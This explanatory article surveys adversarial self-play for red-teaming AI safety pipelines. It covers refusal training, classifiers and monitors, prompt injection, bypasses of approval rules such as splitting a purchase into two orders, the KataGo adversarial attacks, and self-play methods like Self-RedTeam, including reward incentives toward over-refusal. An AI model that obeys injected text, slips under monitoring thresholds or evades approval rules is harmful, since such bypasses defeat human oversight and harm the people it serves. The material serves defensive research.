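# Adversarial self-play for finding bypasses in AI safety pipelines

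## What is a safety pipeline, and what counts as a bypass?

Adversarial self-play trains two AI agents against each other. The attacker scores when it makes a system break its own rules, and the defender scores when it resists and still does its task. Both keep learning, so each faces an opponent that improves. The method comes from programs that learned games by playing against themselves, and AI developers now use it to look for weaknesses in their safeguards before hostile users find them.

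The target is usually a language model together with the protections around it. A company that offers a model to the public adds software that scans inputs and outputs, limits on the tools the model can use, people who approve risky actions, and staff who can close accounts. These protections and the model's own training make up its safety pipeline. A bypass is a way to get an outcome that the pipeline's rules forbid while the rules stay in force.

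An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a company's AI agent buys office supplies and needs a manager's approval for any purchase over $500. If a manager raises the limit to $1,000 and the agent then makes a $900 purchase, that is not a bypass. Ordering the wrong paper is a mistake but not a bypass, because no rule forbade it. If the agent spends $900 on a purchase without approval while the limit is still $500, that is a bypass, whether an outsider tricked the model or the payment software didn't enforce the rule as intended.

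### One request through the layers

Suppose an employee asks this agent for six desk lamps. The first safeguard to apply is the model's trained behaviour. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules rank highest, followed by those of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Text the model encounters while it works, such as a supplier's web page, has no authority.

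Attacks on this layer are commonly called jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help its policy forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. For example, if a supplier's page contains an instruction to add an extra item to the basket and the agent obeys, the employee who wanted lamps is the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its July 2026 models, calls this an "indirect" prompt injection. In a "direct" prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions.

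GPT-5.6 is a useful example because OpenAI described its pipeline in some detail. OpenAI treats all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it applies its heaviest safeguards in those areas. Trained refusals come first here too. On a test of severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor GPT-5.5 (95.8%). On harmless questions about advanced biology, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. A developer has to report over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, alongside the safety score because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

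The next part of the pipeline is the classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. Sol and Terra have a kind that monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating an answer. When those numbers form a pattern that tends to precede harmful text, the system pauses the answer as it is being sent to the user. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system either blocks the rest or lets it continue.

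A two-tier monitor also scans the messages in every conversation with any of the three models. The first tier is a fast, crude filter that only picks out content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. That content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify answers under a written taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. Splitting the work this way presumably saves compute, but OpenAI has reported that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some earlier launches.

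On OpenAI's test sets, the whole two-tier monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the truly violating examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity (its recall), so it missed roughly one in five of the violating cybersecurity examples. OpenAI built those sets from borderline and difficult cases, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic may be quite different.

An agent needs tools to take actions, and the permissions on those tools form another layer of the safety pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists agent sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) and configurable network access as protections of the product, separate from anything the model learned in training. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a payment tool that rejects any order above $500, whatever text the model received.

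Human approval is a weaker safeguard if it relies on the model to ask for it. OpenAI gives its computer-using models a confirmation policy, a written instruction about when to pause and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. This is a large improvement, but failures remain because the approval step only happens if the model decides to ask. A payment tool that requires a manager's signature doesn't depend on the model's judgement in this way.

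The slowest layer reviews accounts. A month of messages can look suspicious even if each one looks innocent, so OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It can then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, withdraw access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ban the user.

OpenAI presents Astra's safeguards as an extension of the GPT-5.6 stack. The main additions are a real-time monitor for harmful actions the model starts on its own and a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that look risky. The stricter boundary connects two layers, because what OpenAI learns about an account now changes how the model behaves. Layers can also get worse from one release to the next. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of two later models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, according to a passage of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System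 Card* (2026) that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Technical layers and governance layers

Most of the layers the lamp request has reached so far are technical, meaning software that acts on a message or an action. Other layers are rules that determine which people may approve what, who gets access to which capabilities, and what record must exist afterwards.

OpenAI also has governance rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Other rules set access tiers. Through special programmes for GPT-5.6, vetted security researchers and life scientists receive help that OpenAI withholds from everyone else, though OpenAI still monitors their use and keeps the most dangerous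 help off limits. Some rules take effect when a technical alarm goes off. If the monitoring of OpenAI's internal training runs raises a highest-priority alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws some of the same lines, with access control in a separate class from the alignment of a model's behaviour and from detection and intervention. For the purchasing agent, the layers and their bypasses might look like this:

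| Layer | Rule | A bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Only the employer and the employee may instruct the agent | The agent buys an item because a supplier's page ordered it to |
| Classifier | Fraudulent requests never reach the agent | A fraudulent request passes as routine |
| Tool permission | The payment tool pays approved suppliers only | Money reaches an unapproved seller through an approved one |
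| Monitoring | Unusual spending triggers a review | Unusual spending stays below every alarm threshold |
| Approval rule (governance) | A manager approves any purchase above $500 | The manager approves a summary that omits the costliest item |
| Access tier (governance) | Only finance staff may use the version with a higher limit | Somebody else works through a finance employee's account |
| Audit record (governance) | Every purchase has a record of who asked and who approved | The purchase goes through and the record names the wrong person |

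The hard cases fall between the two groups. Suppose the agent needs $900 worth of chairs and places two orders of $450. The company's rule requires a manager's approval for a purchase this large, but the payment tool checks each order separately against the limit and correctly lets both through. The purchase breaks the company's rule, even though no classifier made a mistake and the model may not have received any hostile input.

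Little published research covers failures of this sort. Researchers mostly write about jailbreaks and prompt injections, and seldom use the term "governance bypass", even when an experiment ends in a broken business rule. This is probably partly because jailbreaks are easier to test. A tester can run one against a model thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas testing an approval rule requires a manager or a believable simulation of one. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra covers some of these failures, including compromised trusted identities and harmless-looking steps that a user spreads over several sessions or accounts and then combines.

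### How testers keep score

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. It starts from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see, change and try, and what counts as success. For the purchasing agent, the threat model might be that the attacker controls the text of one supplier's page, cannot see the agent's instructions, has ten attempts, and succeeds if the agent pays out more than $500 without approval. Changing any of these terms can change the result of the test.

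In its cybersecurity threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so needing a fresh jailbreak for each exchange would make the attack slow and laborious. On this view, a jailbreak that works on only one request still bypasses the refusal layer but is tolerable.

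A judge, which is a program or a model, then decides who won. For the purchasing agent, the judge could be a short script that compares the payment ledger with the approval records. For a conversation about biology, it is usually another language model with a grading guide, and it makes mistakes.

The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 indirect prompt injections and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged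 over scenarios, at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The per-attempt rates for the same models would be much smaller.

An attack's measured success also depends on which layers were switched on. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol and applied it to a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards working, the same attack scored 10.0%, and after further repairs it scored 0%. The 83.0% result is a fair measurement of the attack, but only the 10.0% and 0% results describe the pipeline.

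### Why train an attacker

Developers test new models against collections of known attacks, but these tests reveal fewer weaknesses as models learn to resist the attacks. On OpenAI's "Connectors" test, a set of known prompt injections hidden in tool outputs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the test because recent models no longer failed it. Despite its perfect score, GPT-5.5 was still vulnerable to new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces an attacker, trained by self-play, that could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

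We should expect this from a fixed test, because it contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of. The developer fixes the weaknesses it reveals, and after a few rounds the score mostly measures those fixes. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. OpenAI therefore runs a second kind of jailbreak test, in which the attacker reads the model's replies and adjusts over several turns. The model passes only if it withholds harmful help in all n attempts.

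Human testers adapt well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing that OpenAI had reported by launch, often within hours. The institute had help that a criminal would lack, including live readings from the classifiers and the exact wording of the policy. But OpenAI had by then used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for the same kind of flaw. The institute's success despite those searches is a reason to doubt that machines will make human red-teamers unnecessary.

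The better argument for automation is that it can produce more attacks. OpenAI points out that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and yield far too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model on. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A human team has to come back for each new round of testing, while a trained attacker can run all day against every new version. Its successful attacks can also be used directly to train the defender.

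The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Suppose the attacker writes a hundred messages to the purchasing agent, and three of them lead to a payment above the limit. The judge gives those three a score of 1 and the rest 0. An algorithm then adjusts the attacker's internal settings to make messages like those three more likely, and the attacker writes a hundred more. The attacker needs no examples of good attacks, so it can find attacks that no tester had imagined.

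The attacker will also learn whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. OpenAI revised the grading in its direct prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.6 partly to make the grader harder to fool. The purchasing agent's judge could make the opposite mistake. If it looks only for single payments above $500, it won't reward the attacker for the two chair orders, and the training will miss the bypass the company most needed to know about.

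## What did game-playing programs teach about self-play?

The danger of rewarding the wrong thing was already clear in the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up weighted features of the board. The most important feature was how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Samuel noted that if a programmer gave this feature the wrong sign, the program would choose moves that lost its pieces and would get better at losing them with practice.

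### From checkers to Go

Samuel wanted the program to find most of the weights itself. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it was better at checkers than he was. In one mode the program played both sides, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. Self-play supplies the many games a program needs at that stage without a human opponent.

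People still had to think of the features. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a later version that played much better but still couldn't beat checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nonetheless left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

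The next advance came from backgammon. A player who wins after 50 or 60 moves has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, tackled this with a neural network that estimates the outcome of the game from any position. After each move, training nudges the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one. If the network gave White a 60% chance before a move and 70% after it, the 60% was probably too low. The change in the network's weights w after move t is

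Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k up to t. Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With λ = 0.7, the position one move further back gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%. At the end of the game the real result takes the place of the next estimate, and over many games this information spreads back to the opening.

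TD-Gammon chose the moves for both sides from the start, when its weights were random and a game could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw position of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. With hand-made features, TD-Gammon came close to the best humans. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The dice probably helped, since they push self-play into positions that neither side would have chosen.

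DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. Its network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to explore many continuations, and it usually settles on a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the search can keep supplying better moves to train on. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, which removed the need to build expert knowledge into a new program for each game.

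AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network as its opponent only after that network had won at least 55% of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version.

### Why beating the latest version can go in circles

Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A successor trained against it will learn to play paper, the next will learn scissors, and the third will learn rock. Each version beats the one before, so the programs appear to improve steadily, even though the third successor plays exactly like the original. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

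In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to everything the opponent has played so far instead of only the latest move. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors against itself starts with one rock, always plays the best move against its own history, and keeps its current move when two are equally good. It will then play three papers, six scissors and nine rocks. The runs keep getting longer, but the history grows faster, so the share of each move slowly approaches one third. No opponent can exploit a player who mixes the three moves equally. The equivalent in training is to keep old versions of an agent and draw opponents from all of them. This protection against exploitation applies only to the mixture over the whole history, so the latest version may still be easy to beat.

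Old versions of one agent may also share a blind spot. Training against a population adds opponents that learned in different ways. In a method called policy-space response oracles, the trainer scores every agent in the population against every other and calculates the strongest mixture of opponents. It then trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds the new agent to the population, and repeats the process.

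DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained a population of agents that DeepMind called a league. In StarCraft, an army that beats one opponent may be helpless against another, so AlphaStar's main agents had to do well against all opponents. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, some in the current main agents and some in the league as a whole. An exploiter could use a strategy that most opponents would defeat, as long as it exposed a weakness that the main agents could then train to fix. OpenAI's GPT-Red borrows from this approach by training its attacker against a population of defenders.

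### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by AlphaZero-style self-play without a league of exploiters. With enough search, it plays far better than any human. It also seemed hard to exploit. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI explains that its researchers chose Go because withstanding an opponent is the main design goal of a Go program, while for most AI systems it is one goal among many.

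*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker to beat a copy of KataGo that was frozen so it couldn't learn. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but had no access to the weights. It played repeatedly against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play a program assumes its opponent plays as it does. Because the attacker started with a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

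The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules that computer programs use, a few stray enemy stones cancelled KataGo's points for a large territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The attacker trained with 0.13% of the compute that KataGo had used, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

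They repeated the training against this repaired version, and the second attacker found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network misjudges whether such a ring is safe. For most of a game it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program set to search 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When Wang and colleagues raised the search to 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which is much less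 than building a comparable program would need but still substantial.

This attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three players form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The attack is strong evidence that such cycles persist even at KataGo's level, although some theorists had argued that they become rarer as players of a real game get stronger.

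Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attack would transfer to programs it had not trained against. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. It won even these few games while using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a player of its ordinary strength should have won none.

People transferred the attack to other programs much better than the trained attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know,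 nobody had exploited the weakness before the trained attacker found it.

### Attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against a version trained this way, even when that version searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. Using a slightly different form of the ring attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

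*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair over a longer period, along with two others. By the end of 2023 KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, including some that online players had discovered. A new ring attacker still beat it in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the level it needs for superhuman play. The attack weakened when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but another ring attacker beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.

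The second repair was closer to the adversarial self-play that AI developers now use. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normally. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and the final version could also beat all the earlier attackers.

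The ninth and last attacker, however, won 42% of its games against that final version at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection. But every attacker had found another version of the same ring attack. To a human, the differences are subtle and no version is much harder to stop than another. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but not ring attacks in general.

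The third repair tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board by building up from small local patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly top human level with enough search, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games against it. They regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that only meets an opponent with the same strength and reasoning is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

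These results suggest that pure self-play is a poor way for a program to find its own rare weaknesses. It is less clear that attack and defence training must fail, because the supply of attacks limited what Tseng and colleagues could test. Over their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, so training against more, and more varied, attackers might eventually protect against the whole family of attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster attack methods, population training, or a defender that keeps learning while under attack.

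Other researchers have tried to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the Go attack, which relies on computationally intensive training and tree search, with MADRID, which trains no attacker. MADRID searches directly for situations in which a trained agent plays badly, and keeps examples of many different kinds. This helps find a variety of weaknesses but does not fix them.

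### From Go to language models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a set-up much like the attack on KataGo. They left a chatbot unchanged and used a second language model to write questions for it. A separate classifier labelled each reply as offensive or not. The chatbot and the attacker were both built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model.

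Without any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That amounted to 18,444 failures that nobody had to find by hand. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but by then 78% of the questions shared a single word, because the attacker had settled on variations of one hypothetical question. This narrowing to one or a few kinds of attack is called mode collapse. It follows from the reward, which is as high for the thousandth copy of a successful question as for a new discovery.

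Perez and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing. A stronger penalty gave more varied questions but fewer successes. At one setting, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. However, 36% of the human questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% of the machine's, so a developer who used only the human questions would have seen fewer cases of an innocent question getting an offensive answer.

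In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human testers on models of three sizes. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. An attacker whose training ended with last year's model will therefore probably become less useful, as a fixed test does.

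Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, trained populations of both attackers and defenders, using small models of 3 billion parameters. Each contest was a conversation of three exchanges. The first attack came from a human-written collection, and the attacker wrote the other two. In each round of training, a new attacker learned to beat a mixture of the existing defenders, and then a new defender learned to resist a mixture of the attackers. The attackers earned a bonus for variety, which was meant to prevent the collapse that Perez and colleagues had seen.

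Ma and colleagues judged success with a toxicity model, which scores how harmful a reply is. During training, the share of first attacks that succeeded fell from 52% to 1%. The later attacks, which the trained attackers wrote, still succeeded about 10% of the time against the final defenders. The attackers also improved, and their success rate against an untrained defender rose from 40% to 70%.

The most informative test compared these models with ones trained against a single fixed opponent. In the table below, the attacker won if the score is positive, meaning the replies were harmful on average, and the defender won if it is negative.

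| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained in the population | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Trained in the population | −6.90 |

Both models that trained against a fixed opponent did well against it but lost to an opponent from the population. A developer who tested such a defender only against its training opponent would have thought it safe.

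Ma and colleagues also measured exploitability, the total amount that the two sides could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 rounds. Nobody can calculate the true best reply in a game this large, so the figure depends on how good a reply the trainers found. KataGo would have looked almost unexploitable in tests against only other strong Go programs. The toxicity model also supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so these results wouldn't show whether the defenders had learned to score well with replies that a person would call harmful.

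### What changes when the game is a safety contest

Samuel considered checkers a good subject for machine learning partly because it has a definite goal and definite, known rules. He noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Safety lacks them too. A Go program can determine the winner by counting the score, but a model that judges conversations can be wrong. Perez and colleagues warn that theirs could flag harmless replies and miss whole types of harmful ones. Even in Go, the first attack on KataGo won through a scoring convention that most human players would consider a technicality.

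An attacker targeting a language model also has many more possible moves than a Go player. A Go board has 361 points, so a player never has more than 362 choices, counting the pass. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Most of those messages are gibberish, but some may still work as attacks. An attacker targeting an AI agent may also be able to change a web page, a file or the order of events. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because an attacker has so few options there, yet nine rounds of training still didn't exhaust the variations on one trick.

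In Go, both players need the same skills, so one network can play both sides and learn from both. The attacker and defender of a safety pipeline have different jobs. In the purchasing agent example, the attacker needs to get only one payment above the limit through, while the defender has to stop every such payment and still buy the lamps.

The defender must also be helpful, which breaks the symmetry of the game. Unlike a Go program, which cannot protect itself by refusing to play, a language model can refuse every request. If its reward depends on harm but not on helpfulness, as it did for Ma and colleagues, the defender isn't penalized for refusing too much. They found that safety training made the defender less helpful, although the loss was smaller when they trained on conversations of three or more exchanges. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer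 Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method based on a game in which a single score covers both the safety and the quality of the defender's answer. The defender's objective is to raise that score and the attacker's is to lower it, so their objectives stay exactly opposed even though usefulness counts.

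## How are an attacker and a defender trained against each other?

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington describe the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model gets different instructions for each role, and each training step updates the weights that both roles share.

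### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a seed prompt, a short, plain request from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half of the seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half ask for something harmless that sounds similar, such as a program that reads public government files.

The attacker reasons in private before rewriting the seed. It should make a harmful seed's purpose harder to spot, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and also reasons in private before replying. Neither side's reasoning counts toward the verdict.

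The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. It outputs three labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A formula turns these labels into a score for each side, and the training algorithm uses the scores from a batch of rounds to update the model. In the next batch, the updated attacker plays against the updated defender.

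The attacker rewrites half the seeds of each kind. The defender receives the rest unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the project's senior authors, explains that the loop is meant to counter mode collapse, in which an attacker keeps repeating a narrow set of successful attacks. Developers often attack a frozen model, collect the successful attacks and pass them to another team for training. The attacker is prone to mode collapse in this setup. If the defender learns at the same time, an attack stops earning rewards soon after the attacker discovers it, so the attacker has to find another.

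### How the rewards work

The defender's reward has two main terms. The harm term is +h if the reply is harmless and −h if it is harmful. The refusal term is +r if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −r if it does the reverse. The attacker receives the exact opposite of both. With h and r set to 1, the defender's reward works out as follows:

| Prompt | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
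|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives the harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Half of the seeds are harmless so that the defender has to learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2 in every round and have nothing left to learn. With an even mix, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2.

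The rewards still favour caution. Suppose the defender estimates that a prompt is harmful with probability q, and that answering a harmful prompt means giving harmful help. Refusing earns 2q on average, while answering earns −2q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − 4q. Refusing therefore earns a higher average reward whenever q is above one third, so the defender should refuse some prompts that are probably harmless. For other values of h and r, the threshold is r/(h + 2r). A larger refusal term moves it towards one half but never beyond. The choice of h and r therefore determines how much over-refusal the developer accepts.

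The third row of the table shows a cruder part of the scoring. If somebody asks for help with a scam, explaining how people can recognize such scams may be the best possible reply. But unless the judge counts that reply as a refusal, it scores no higher than a needless refusal of a harmless request.

The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping a harmful seed harmful and a harmless seed harmless. Without it, the attacker would do better to turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, because it can earn 2 from a harmful prompt but never more than 0 from a harmless one (see the table). The defender would then lose the even mix of harmful and harmless prompts that discourages it from refusing everything. Both roles also earn a small bonus for following the required format, which separates their private reasoning from their answer.

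### From rewards to a better model

A raw score is of little use in training without a normal score to compare it with. Self-RedTeam therefore subtracts the average score from each raw score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It does this separately for the attacker and the defender.

Suppose the defender refuses three out of four harmful prompts and gives harmful help on the fourth. Leaving out the format and rewriting bonuses, the defender scores 2, 2, 2 and −2, while the attacker scores −2, −2, −2 and 2. The attacker's scores have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of about 1.73. When they are normalized separately from the defender's, the one success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58, so the success gets three times the weight of a failure in the update. The defender's one mistake gets the same extra weight. If the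 algorithm pooled all eight scores, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 2, so the attacker's success would count as +1 and each failure as −1. Liu and colleagues found separate normalization critical for a model that learns both roles.

The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model, and it penalizes drift from the original model's way of writing, as Perez and colleagues did with their attacker.

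Even so, the game damages ordinary conversation, because the judge checks whether a reply is safe and whether it is a refusal, but not whether it is any good. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a strong reference model, Qwen2.5-14B won 36.9% of comparisons before self-play and 21.0% after it. (Qwen is a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

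Liu and colleagues therefore add supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They gave the original model 30,000 harmless prompts, kept its answers, and had it write reasoning that could have led to each one. The model also trains on these examples during self-play, which brings it closer to its old conversational style. The win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the model lost some of the safety gain. On WildJailbreak's test of disguised harmful requests, it gave harmful replies to 27.2% of requests after self-play alone and 37.2% with the supervised training added.

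Private reasoning seems to cause much of the damage to conversation. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained by self-play without reasoning or supervised examples, it kept a win rate of 37.7%, and 30.8% of the disguised harmful requests worked against it. Both results were about as good as the full method's or better. Reasoning was more useful for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After self-play, Llama answered 85.2% of harmless requests that looked harmful when it reasoned first, but only 52.8% without reasoning.

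### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three were Qwen2.5 models, one was Llama 3.1 8B, and one was a copy of that Llama model with its refusals removed. They also trained defender-only versions with the same reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of prompts instead of an attacker.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The middle three columns give the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply. HarmBench here consists of attacks written in advance against other models, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people had already used.

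| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only with supervised training | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with supervised training | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

The defender-only models quickly learned to resist almost everything in their training set, but they were less resistant to WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Ma and colleagues found much the same with a fixed attacker.

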